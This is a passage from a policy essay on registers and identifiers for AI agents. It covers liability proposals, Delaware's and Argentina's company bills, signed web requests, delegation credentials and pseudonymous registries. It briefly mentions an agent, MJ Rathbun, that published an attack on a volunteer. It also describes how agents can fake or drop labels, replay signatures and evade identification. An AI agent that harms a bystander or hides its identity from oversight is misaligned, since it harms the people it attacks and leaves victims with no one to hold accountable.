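The surety bond is money pledged in advance to cover claims. The operator would post it through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds when certain conditions are met. The dispute procedure would be in a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

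Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price an agent's risk. Insured agents would then attract more business, which would lead more operators to register, so the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. This seems plausible for agents that trade, whose suppliers can insist on a bond. But the basic tier, which private individuals would be most likely to use, offers operators very little.

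Limited liability is a strong incentive to register, but victims bear the losses that operators are spared unless a bond or insurance covers them, and only the full tier requires a bond. Werbach's safeguard is "veil-piercing", in which a court ignores the separate legal entity and makes the person behind it pay. Courts would have to decide case by case when an operator deserved this.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that Werbach's remedies apply only after an agent has exceeded its registered function. It proposes software that compares each act with the agent's registered authority and either blocks any act outside it or refers the act to a person. That would be better for victims, but every participating business would have to run the software, which is a much greater burden than looking up a number.

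### Thin and thick identity

A register that links each agent to a person provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need thick identity, the ability to tell one AI from another, because operators can't foresee or prevent much of what their agents do. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, their shorter article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains why by comparing agents to employees. When a Walmart employee goes rogue, the law doesn't necessarily make the shareholders pay. It can instead hold liable the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. Arbel and colleagues think the law could influence an agent similarly, by making its goals harder to reach when it misbehaves. The agent wouldn't have to be conscious, but the penalty would have to fall on the agent that misbehaved, since punishing Anthropic's Claude wouldn't deter Qwen,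 another company's model.

One proposal would create a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Whoever formed one would have to disclose the human owners. The government would issue the A-corp a secure digital key, and the owners would give the key to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. An act would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried a certificate made with the key.

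Registering A-corps rather than individual agents avoids the question of whether an agent and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. If they all act under the same key, the law would treat them as one A-corp. The register would also be much smaller and easier to audit than one that listed every copy.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop inside A-corps without regulators having to define it. Agents need computing power and money to achieve anything. The A-corp would hold both, and a court could seize them. An AI manager that shared its key with an erratic agent would risk losing these resources, so it would have reason to share authority only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and dissolve.

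This is the most speculative part of the proposal. It assumes that agents weigh future losses of resources against immediate gains, but an agent whose task is about to end has little to lose. It also assumes that the A-corp holds the agent's resources, but an operator could pay the agent's bills from an ordinary bank account. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption will be enough, and they want mandatory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare. The thin half of the proposal is less speculative, since knowing the owner's name helps a victim whether or not the AI responds to punishment.

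### A broken supply contract

Suppose a café chain orders 2,000 mugs for $20,000 from an online shop run by an agent, and pays an $8,000 deposit. The agent spends the deposit on advertising and never delivers the mugs. The chain buys the same mugs elsewhere for $26,000, which is $6,000 more than the agreed price. Including the deposit, it has lost $14,000. The agent's business has $9,000 left.

Without a register, the chain has only the shop's name and an email address, and it might have to get a court order against the payment company to learn whom to sue.

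Under Hadfield's proposal, the café chain would have checked the agent's registration before paying, so it would know where to send the papers. If the law made the user liable, the chain could claim the full $14,000 from the user. If the agent were a legal person, the chain could collect only the agent's own $9,000, plus any insurance. The authority could also revoke the registration, which would protect future customers but wouldn't help the chain.

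Under Werbach's proposal, the outcome depends on the tier of registration. Basic registration would give the chain an identifier to cite in a complaint. Standard registration would name the deployer, but if limited liability worked as it does for companies, the chain would get only $9,000 unless a court pierced the corporate veil. Under full registration, a bond of, say, $10,000 and the business's remaining money would together cover the whole loss.

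If the shop belonged to an A-corp, the A-corp would owe the money if the order confirmation carried a valid certificate. Its owners would also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Without a valid certificate, the A-corp would not have made a contract, and the chain would have to find another way to recover its deposit.

| Arrangement | Whom the chain sues | What it can recover |
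|---|---|---|
| Register, with the user liable | The user | $14,000, if the user can pay |
| Register, with the agent a legal person | The agent | $9,000, plus any insurance |
| Standard registration | The registered business | $9,000 |
| Full registration with a $10,000 bond | The registered business | $14,000 |
| A-corp, valid certificate | The A-corp | $9,000, or more if the owners were at fault |
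| A-corp, no certificate | Nobody under the contract | Nothing under the contract |

In every arrangement in the table except the one where the certificate is missing, the chain leads to somebody the victim can sue. The arrangements differ mostly in how much money that defendant has. The more legally independent the agent is from its operator, the less the victim can collect, unless the law also requires a bond, insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

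### Whether existing law is enough

The main objection to these proposals is that the law already holds people responsible for the software they use, so agents need no legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that Workday, which supplied AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent.

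Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) shows how ordinary liability law could adapt to agents. The user would remain largely liable for an agent that does narrow tasks under close supervision, and responsibility would shift towards the developer as the user's control decreases. Britain has taken this approach to self-driving cars. According to the brief, courts should be able to use the classification when they decide whether someone took reasonable care.

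Desai and Riedl (2026) are sceptical of applying rules made for humans to software. They argue that modern software engineering already addresses several of the worries about agents, with methods arguably stronger than those the law uses to discipline a human agent. They point especially to client-server systems, in which one program has to request a service from another. For example, a payment server could refuse any order above $500, which would prevent larger payments and the need for lawsuits over them.

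Supporters of registration reply that someone has to find the responsible person first. The claimants in the Air Canada and Workday cases knew which company to sue, but Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent that attacked him. Interface concedes in its brief that harm from agents may be hard to trace, partly because people don't always know they are dealing with one. Limits on a server help only when its operator knows in advance what to refuse, and a blog post criticising a volunteer looks much like any other blog post.

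Existing law may also reward operators for controlling their agents less, if their liability depends on how much control they have. *Law at the Speed of AI* attributes this point to the legal scholar Noam Kolt. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, might have benefited from such a rule. Kolt (2026) argues that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents visible.

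The reply is convincing about finding the responsible person, but it doesn't show that agents need legal personhood. A register that links each agent to a human operator is enough if the law holds that operator liable, and this is the simpler version of Hadfield's proposal. The register might not require legislation. According to AI Frontiers, a design from an August 2026 workshop could start with industry standards and disclose an agent's data only through due process.

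The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to personhood itself, warning that it would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosed owners and revocable credentials would restrain the agents. But a government could impose all three without letting agents control property through a separate entity. The case for personhood depends on whether penalties can change what an agent does, which has yet to be shown.

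### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering the most detailed version of these ideas. A resolution announced by Delaware News, the state's press service, directed Delaware's AI Commission to draft a law for testing agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2 June 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as manager and a single owner, called the member.

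The AIC's public certificate would name the member, describe the company's purpose and state that an AI agent manages it. The company would also need a registered agent, a person or firm in Delaware that accepts legal papers for it. The registered agent would have to represent more than 50 other entities and keep a physical office staffed during business hours. Technical details of the AI would go in a separate operating agreement, and the member could change the AI without amending that agreement as long as the agreement's summary of the AI stayed correct. This would avoid some of the problems with registering an agent's configuration.

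Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to give them the member's name and contact details, a registration number and a warning about the liability shield. Hadfield would instead make the counterparty check the registration. Delaware's disclosure rule would be less work for customers, but a dishonest operator could ignore it.

The member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts as long as the company stayed adequately capitalised, with a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. If the money ran low, the member would have to add more, and creditors could enforce that duty. In the mug example, the café chain could therefore pursue the member for the missing $5,000. The member would also lose protection if they used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if they knew or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. A newsletter, The Innovation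 Attorney, points out that the statutory duties do not by themselves determine whether a particular contract signed by the agent binds the company, which also matters in the mug example.

The Secretary of State could suspend a participant or order its AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion of a violation. The company could appeal only to the committee that runs the programme, not to a court. This power is similar to Hadfield's off-switch. Applicants would need a plan for meeting their obligations to customers if the state used it.

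Delaware would begin with a 30-month trial open only to Delaware entities. A hobbyist could not apply in their own name but could form a company and apply through it. The AIC could test its services only with other entities, not with individual consumers. The member's name would be public, but the member would also be an entity, so a search might reveal only the name of a second company. Other records that participants gave the programme would be exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

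Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, defended the plan in Fortune (2026). They argued that giving an autonomous system a legal identity makes its conduct traceable and creates an entity that can be sued for damages. The state also has a financial interest. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would add to this. The bill's main drafter said the liability shield would be the incentive for companies to take part.

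Critics object mostly to that shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found it too generous. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of such systems, and noted that another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubted the shield would work at all. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the bill was still a draft on 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it in 2027.

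### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would have let AI agents run companies with no human involvement. The bill was part of a plan to replace the companies law of 1972, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. An automated company would have had to state in its charter that it was automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would also have had to pay from its own assets for any harm its agents caused.

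Arbel and colleagues liked the liability rule but thought victims would struggle to use it. The bill had no public register of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of the human owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent had caused the harm. They also said the naming rule provided a label but no means of control.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. He saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). Opponents raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs, and the Senate was still divided on 11 August, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026). iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*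 (2026) reports that the government backed down eight days later and that these companies would have to include a responsible person. The change moved Argentina from thick identity towards thin, but a responsible person on file helps a victim only if the agent can be connected to the company.

### Agents that sell nothing

Hadfield's argument for registering agents is explicitly about economic transactions. MJ Rathbun signed no contracts and sold nothing, but one part of the argument still applies. To sue for libel, Shambaugh would have needed a defendant and an address as much as the café chain. Hadfield notes that private registers can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. Shambaugh never agreed to deal with the agent, so protecting bystanders like him would take a public register.

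The duty to check works much less well for a hobbyist's agent, because revocation works by taking away an agent's income, and a hobbyist's agent may have none. Legislators could extend the duty to the businesses that supply the agent. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account and models from several companies, and if GitHub and those companies had all been required to check its registration, revocation might have stopped it within hours. But this would go well beyond Hadfield's proposal. GitHub would have to screen millions of people who buy nothing from it, and an agent that ran on its operator's own computer would need far fewer suppliers.

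The incentives to register are also weaker. Limited liability might appeal to a hobbyist who worries about a lawsuit, but someone who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to want it. If MJ Rathbun's operator had taken Werbach's standard registration, Shambaugh would have had the operator's name but perhaps a smaller legal claim. An A-corp with no assets to lose would have done little to restrain the agent.

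The cost could also be out of proportion for hobbyists, who under Delaware's draft would have to form a company, pay an application fee, put up capital and hire a registered agent. Drone owners only have to fill in a form and pay $5, and an unknown number still don't register.

For hobbyists, the registered agent is probably the most useful part of company registration to borrow. This intermediary could hold the operator's name and address, accept legal papers and pass them on, so that a victim could start a claim without the operator's home address appearing in a public register. To give operators a reason to sign up, a legislature could require registration before an AI agent gets access to a payment account. Banks could enforce this fairly easily, but it would miss AI agents that never handle money.

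## Technical designs for agent identifiers

An intermediary that holds an operator's name can help a victim only if something connects the agent to the intermediary's records. Engineers have proposed several kinds of identifier, from a name that an agent gives itself to a key locked inside a computer chip. Some are harder to fake than others, but none prevents an operator from running an agent without one. As of late 2026, several large companies' agents sign at least some of their web requests, but Meta's Muse, apparently the busiest agent, signs very few.

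### Self-declared labels

A program's request for a web page normally includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program. An agent could put its own name there or in a separate line. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a line called Agent-Identity for the agent's system and version. Every web server can already read such lines, so each website could start using them without waiting for others.

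The label does not prove an agent's identity, because any program can copy it. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that malicious bots pose as trusted AI assistants and that security systems have trouble telling the two apart. A label can also mislead without any intent to deceive. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, notes that an agent using the Chromium browser may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly.

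Websites can compare the label with the internet addresses a company publishes for its agents. This catches crude impostors, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. According to Meunier and Major, buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, so few private operators would do it.

Dropping the label is even easier than faking it, since an agent can use an ordinary browser's label instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of 30 agents published stable labels and address ranges that websites could check. Six used labels like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

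Thousands of people may use software with the same label, so the label poses little risk to their privacy, but a victim can't use it to find the operator.

### Signed requests

To sign an agent's requests digitally, its provider creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on the web. Anyone can then use the public key to check a signature, which only someone with the private key can produce. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, applies this method to web requests.

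Under Meunier and Major's draft, the agent adds three lines to its request to a website. One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third gives the web address of the public key. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. The address serves as the identifier, so the provider can replace an old key without losing its reputation.

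A valid signature proves to the website that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a simple script could use the same key, so the signature does not prove that an AI model was involved either. A bystander like Shambaugh would not see the signature unless the website passed it on.

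Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity layer lets a website see who is making a request but not whether to allow it. This is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of good behaviour. The objection matters less for attribution, because a victim mainly wants to know who made the request.

Forging a signature without the private key is impractical, but reusing one may be possible. The draft requires only that the signature cover the website's domain. Anyone who intercepts such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends expiry within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

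The signature also leaves out the body of the request, which would contain the text of a post, unless the agent adds a digest (a short code computed from the content). The draft makes the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. But without a digest, the signature on a request to publish a libellous post would not show that the agent had sent those words.

An agent can stop signing its requests at any time, and a provider with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because the protocol "targets honest clients". They also warn websites not to infer anything from a missing signature, since most web requests do not have one.

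The main privacy risk is that websites could use a key to track a person. The draft therefore recommends keys that represent a company, a role or a product. This works well for users of ChatGPT's agent, whose requests all carry OpenAI's signature, but badly for someone who runs an agent with their own key, because the agent gives every site it visits the same web address.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would let websites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a particular sender. This would suit a site worried about being overloaded, but it would not help a libel victim, because it protects privacy by giving up attribution.

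Keys that many users share cause the opposite problem. If one customer tells a popular agent to spam a forum, the forum can see which company's agent it is but not which customer, so it has to block all of the agent's users or none. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare now has a partial remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. A victim who wanted the customer's name would still have to get it from the agent's provider.

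### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a principal has authorised an agent to do certain things, usually up to a limit and until a certain date. Suppose Maria lets an agent spend up to $500 on a trip before Friday. When the agent books a $320 flight, the airline checks that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers the fare. If the agent then asks a second agent to book a hotel, it can give that agent a credential for at most the remaining $180.

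Otsuka and colleagues call this narrowing "scope attenuation". Each agent in a chain may pass on less authority than it received, but never more. OAuth, the common standard that lets one app act on a user's account in another, handles a single delegation well but not a longer chain of them.

The credential proves to the airline that someone in control of Maria's account approved this kind of purchase. It may also prove her real name, depending on who issued it. A bank has probably seen her passport, but an email provider probably hasn't.

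Some credentials work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copied Maria's could spend her money. A malicious web page might also trick the agent into misusing its valid credential. In either case, the limits cap the damage at $500. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises these organizations to add their own safeguards too, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual, and a receipt the person can use to challenge what the agent did.

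An agent can avoid the credential by working in its user's logged-in browser. Loosemore points out that the service's operator may then be unable to tell the agent from the user. This only partly hinders attribution, because the operator already knows whose account the agent is using.

A credential that names the principal would reveal that name to every business the agent deals with. *Towards an Agent-First Web* suggests a token that links an agent to a person's existing subscription without revealing who the person is, so a newspaper could check that someone had paid. But if the agent showed the same token everywhere, businesses could compare records and work out that they had the same customer.

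### Keys locked in hardware

A private key is usually a file, and anyone who copies the file can use the key. A hardware key stays inside a chip that signs messages without releasing the key. Many computers contain such a chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and people can also buy USB security keys that work similarly. The manufacturer certifies each chip, so an outsider can check that it is genuine.

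*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide register of agents based on these chips. The register would record each chip's fingerprint and let each device support at most one identity per namespace (a section of the register). Operators without a suitable chip could still register, but at a lower level of trust.

| Drake's tier | Where the key is | Difficulty of creating many identities |
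|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM chip | Highest, one chip for each identity |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High, one token for each identity |
| Enclave | A secure area within a processor | Medium, since certification varies by manufacturer |
| Virtual | A simulated TPM in a virtual machine | Medium, but whoever controls the host can create more |
| Declared | An ordinary file | Lowest, with no hardware check |

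In the top two tiers, any service that accepts the identifier can verify that a request involved a particular physical device, but not who owns the device. Drake compares the register to "a birth certificate office, not a police department", and allows agents to register without a human operator. With the design that is hardest to forge, a victim could therefore trace an agent to a device and still find nobody to sue, unless the registrar also had to record a name.

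To fake many identities, an operator would have to buy many devices. If a USB key costs $30, a thousand identities would cost $30,000, which would stop most spammers but not a well-funded propaganda campaign. Malware on a registered computer might also get the chip to sign messages, even though it could not steal the key. An operator could also avoid the hardware requirement by using the declared tier or not registering.

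Hardware identifiers are also the worst of these designs for privacy. Drake wants identities and their reputations to be permanent, and a chip's fingerprint identifies the device everywhere. Someone who buys a second-hand laptop might find that its chip is already registered to the previous owner's agent. Drake would keep the register separate from the services that judge agents' behaviour, so that the registrar does not become a surveillance system. That limits what the registrar knows, but the other services could still use the permanent identifier to combine their records.

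### The August 2026 workshop design

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design that would link an agent to its principal but hide the link from websites. The design came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, attended by 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent registers with a third party, which ties the agent to a principal and issues pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, meaning that each counterparty sees a different one. A shop might know the agent as 7F3A and a bank as C91E, so the two could not match their records by comparing identifiers.

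Hadfield and colleagues leave open how the registry would generate these codes. One common method uses a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

identifier = H(registry's secret, agent, counterparty)

The same inputs always give the same result, so the shop would recognise the agent when it came back. Only the registry, which holds the secret, could work out that 7F3A and C91E belonged to the same agent.

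The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. This would name the principal, set out what the agent may do and who approved it, and list the agent's components, including its provider, its AI models and the tests they had been through. A counterparty could check nothing, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

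A neutral third party could store sensitive information in a data escrow and disclose it only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm.

### From a signed request to a court order

The design does not depend on any particular signing protocol and could be combined with Web Bot Auth.

1. Ortiz registers the agent. The registry checks her passport, passes her name and address to the escrow holder, and issues the identifier 7F3A for use on the forum. The agent creates a key pair for the forum alone, and the registry publishes the public key at a web address ending in 7F3A.
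2. The agent writes a comment that falsely accuses a builder, Sam Lee, of fraud. It signs the forum's domain, the page address and a digest of the comment, with an expiry time of one minute.
3. The forum fetches the public key, checks the signature, publishes the comment and stores the signed request. It does not learn Ortiz's name.
4. Lee complains. The forum removes the comment and blocks 7F3A, which it can do without knowing who is behind it.
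5. Lee has lost a contract and wants compensation, so he sues an unnamed defendant. He asks the court to order the forum to hand over the signed request and the escrow holder to identify the principal.
6. The court decides whether Lee's claim is strong enough to justify this. It can let Ortiz object through the escrow holder, still without giving her name.
7. If the court agrees with Lee, the escrow holder gives him Ortiz's name and address. The court then has to decide whether she is liable for what her agent wrote.

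After the attack on him, Shambaugh could have taken only something like step 4. The later steps depend on technical details that are easy to get wrong. If the agent used one web address for its keys everywhere, every site would see the same address and the pairwise identifiers would be pointless. If the forum kept only the identifier and threw away the signed request, Ortiz could argue that the forum had blamed the wrong agent. If the escrow holder were in another country, Lee might need a second court's help.

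Even with pairwise identifiers, two sites can link an agent that uses the same email address, payment card or account name on both.

The more serious privacy objection is to the registry itself. It would hold a record of every counterparty for which it had issued an identifier, and it could log the time whenever a site fetched a key. After a year, its records might show which clinics, newspapers and political groups a person's agent had dealt with. The drone register reveals far less, mostly just that someone owns a drone. Hadfield and colleagues accept that central registries could expose sensitive information, and want limits on what they collect and clear rules on who may use it.

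Escrow reduces this risk only if different organisations hold the names and the records of activity, so that one hack does not expose both. The registry could also collect less information. If sites kept copies of public keys for a day, the registry would see at most one request a day from each site. If the agent carried a short-lived certificate signed by the registry, the site would not have to contact the registry. These measures would hide how often an agent visited a site. The registry would still know which sites it had issued identifiers for, so if it promised to delete old records, an outside auditor would need to check that it did.

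### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the example, a bank could check Ortiz's passport and give her a signed digital credential. Her software could later prove to the forum that she held a valid credential from an approved bank, without revealing her name, date of birth or account number.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use this method in a prototype called BAID. They argue that holding a key does not prove who is operating the agent or what code the agent is running. BAID therefore stores the owner's biometric data, such as facial features, in the agent's configuration, so that only the owner can activate the agent. The owner uses a zero-knowledge credential to prove that they are a verified person, and a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter without detection,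 links the unnamed owner to the agent. When the agent deals with another party, it proves that it is running the registered program and has its owner's permission, and verification takes milliseconds.

| | Workshop design | BAID |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name | The registry or escrow holder | The institution that checked the person's documents |
| What counterparties see | A different identifier each | A public link between the agent and its unnamed owner |
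| What they learn about the software | Whatever parts of the profile they may consult | Proof that the registered program is running |
| How a victim gets the name | Due process, through the escrow holder | Presumably a court order to the institution |

BAID requires less trust in a registry than the workshop design and proves more about the software. But its public record could link all of a person's agents, so anyone who discovered the owner of one could identify the rest. The workshop design avoids this, and a later system could combine zero-knowledge proofs with pairwise identifiers.

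The program check would work poorly for agents that can edit their own personality file, as MJ Rathbun can. If the registered program included this file, every edit would require a new registration. If it left the file out, the proof would not cover the edits. The biometric check is also limited, since it shows that the owner started the agent, but not that they approved what it did 50 hours later.

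### One operator with many identities

An operator banned from a website can return by registering another agent. Security researchers call creating many false identities a Sybil attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, which seems realistic for software.

Pairwise identifiers can make such attacks harder to notice, because fifty agents with the same principal would look unrelated to a website. The registry could fix this by calculating the identifier from the principal instead of the agent:

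identifier = H(registry's secret, principal, counterparty)

All fifty agents would then show the forum the same code, so the forum could ban their principal without learning a name. Other sites would see different codes. If someone ran a work agent and a hobby agent on the same site, the site could link the two, but this seems acceptable in exchange for effective bans.

This works only within a single registry. An operator could sign up with several competing registries or pay other people to register. Registries could compare names to catch people who registered twice, but that would recreate the central record that the design is meant to avoid. Requiring hardware would make an attack more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

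### Copied and merged agents

Copying an agent interferes less with attribution than with telling agents apart. If Ortiz makes seventeen copies of her agent and each has the same key, websites cannot distinguish them, but every signature can still be traced to her. If someone else gets a copy that contains her key, however, that copy's signatures will also be traced to her. To prevent this, the software could create a new key each time someone installs it and sign nothing until the new operator has registered.

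Merged agents are harder because even an identifier that records both parent agents does not settle which principal is responsible. A cautious rule would give a merged agent only the authority that both principals had granted. If one allowed payments of up to $500 and the other up to $100, the merged agent could spend up to $100. That would limit the damage, but a legislature or court would still have to decide who pays for it.

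An operator can also keep a valid identifier and replace the model behind it. Ramil and colleagues propose detecting this by comparing an agent's behaviour with its registered record. Ordinary updates change behaviour too, so a strict check would probably produce false alarms, and a loose one would miss small but dangerous changes.

### Stolen keys

A stolen key makes an innocent person look responsible, as a copied serial number does in a drone's broadcast. The risk is considerable for agents because they read untrusted web pages and often run on the machine that holds their keys.

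Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The provider can only remove it from the web address where websites look for it, and websites that have saved a copy will keep accepting it until they refresh. An example in the draft allows them to save it for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using a key for up to a day after its owner had removed it. Giving signatures short expiry times does not help, because someone with the private key can keep making new ones.

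A registry could send out warnings about stolen keys faster, but every website would have to check for them. It could also issue certificates that last only an hour, so that a stolen key would soon become useless. The agent would then have to contact the registry every hour, and a failure at the registry could stop thousands of agents at once. Hardware keys protect best against copying, but they do not help if someone takes control of the whole machine.

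### Who runs the registry and who pays

Drake would copy the structure of the domain name system. A central authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would deal with agents. Registrars could earn money by selling memorable names. This is a tested way to run a worldwide register, but the registrar that checks least carefully could gain a competitive advantage. Drake's company, 1id.com, appears in the draft as an issuer of identities, so Drake has an interest in the outcome.

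Blockchains would remove the need for a single operator, but their standards for agents are immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards directly concerned with AI agents had reached final status. Somebody would also still have to check passports and answer court orders, which a blockchain can't do.

A registry could be inexpensive to run. Suppose it registers 100,000 operators, pays $2 to check each one's documents, and handles 500 court orders a year at $200 each. Its first-year cost would be $300,000, or $3 per operator, before security and insurance. That is less than the $5 fee for registering a drone. It is less clear who would accept liability if the registry named the wrong person or a hacker stole its records.

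### Adoption in 2026

Agents have spread across the web much faster than identifiers for them. According to Abu-Fadel, DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents on its network in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of 41.5 percent. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures from the security firm HUMAN showing that Meta and OpenAI sent 89 percent of agent requests in October, and that Meta's personal agent, Muse, alone sent 59 percent.

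*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 agents, of which only ChatGPT's signed its requests. Several others have since started signing theirs. The table is based on *Explaining Web Bot Auth* and *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

| Agent or service | Signed requests |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Signs outbound requests |
| Google-Agent | Signs a subset, which Google calls experimental |
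| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs customers' agents | Signs browser traffic with a service key, with customer-specific keys planned |
| Muse | Has signed a small number since about 12 October |

Muse browses and shops from cloud servers, and before October it did not identify itself at all. Meta did not announce the change, but a DataDome researcher noticed it in the traffic and said that websites still needed other ways to detect Muse. If HUMAN's figures are representative, at most about 41 percent of agent requests in October, plus the small number Muse signed, could have been signed, even if every other agent had signed all of its requests. The true share was probably much lower.

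Websites depend heavily on a few intermediaries to check signatures. Cloudflare checks them across its network, and Rijo lists the web host Vercel, the shopping platform Shopify and the login company Stytch among those that support the protocol. A small website can therefore have its supplier check signatures without writing any code. But even Google advises sites to rely mainly on IP addresses and use signatures as a supplement.

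Agents also lose little by not signing. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. Of these sites, 65.3 percent let all ten in and only 2.4 percent were fully protected. The test measured whether sites stopped bots, not whether they checked signatures, and some sites may welcome automated visitors. Still, an agent that can enter most sites without a signature has little reason to sign, just as CB users had little reason to get a licence.

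Payments are the most likely exception, because card companies can refuse a transaction. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on agent payment schemes that use the same kind of signature.

*FP-Agent* (2026) considers voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. It instead studies fingerprinting, which recognises agents by the technical traces they leave. This can reveal that a visitor is an agent, but not who runs it. Signatures are still useful against impostors. Once a company signs all its requests, a site can reject any request in that company's name that lacks a valid signature, though Meta is still far from signing all of its requests.

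### Standards at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group planned to submit the main specifications for approval by April 2026, according to its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but did not adopt the signing protocol as a working draft until 1 September. Companies were already using the protocol by then, though its details may still change.

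The charter covers agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating those users. A finished standard would therefore identify the agent's provider, and some other system would have to link the agent to a principal. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, would let signing agents publish a description of themselves, which is closer to the workshop's agent profile. Under the charter, the group should also avoid architectural bottlenecks and consider the openness of the web. These concerns are already real, because Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys with it before it treats their traffic as verified.

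In November 2026, Cloudflare discussed the gap that the charter leaves. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers see intermediaries instead of the users behind them, and proposes a collaborative approach. A new coalition is taking the subject to the IETF, though Rijo reports that its members are unnamed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether to tie it to hardware, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*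 project page summarizes the comments and invites further feedback as new material appears.

NIST's questions are mostly about agents inside companies, which already know who their employees are and can decide which software gets a key. Private operators have no employer to issue an identifier or check their documents.

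## Government schemes in the United States and China

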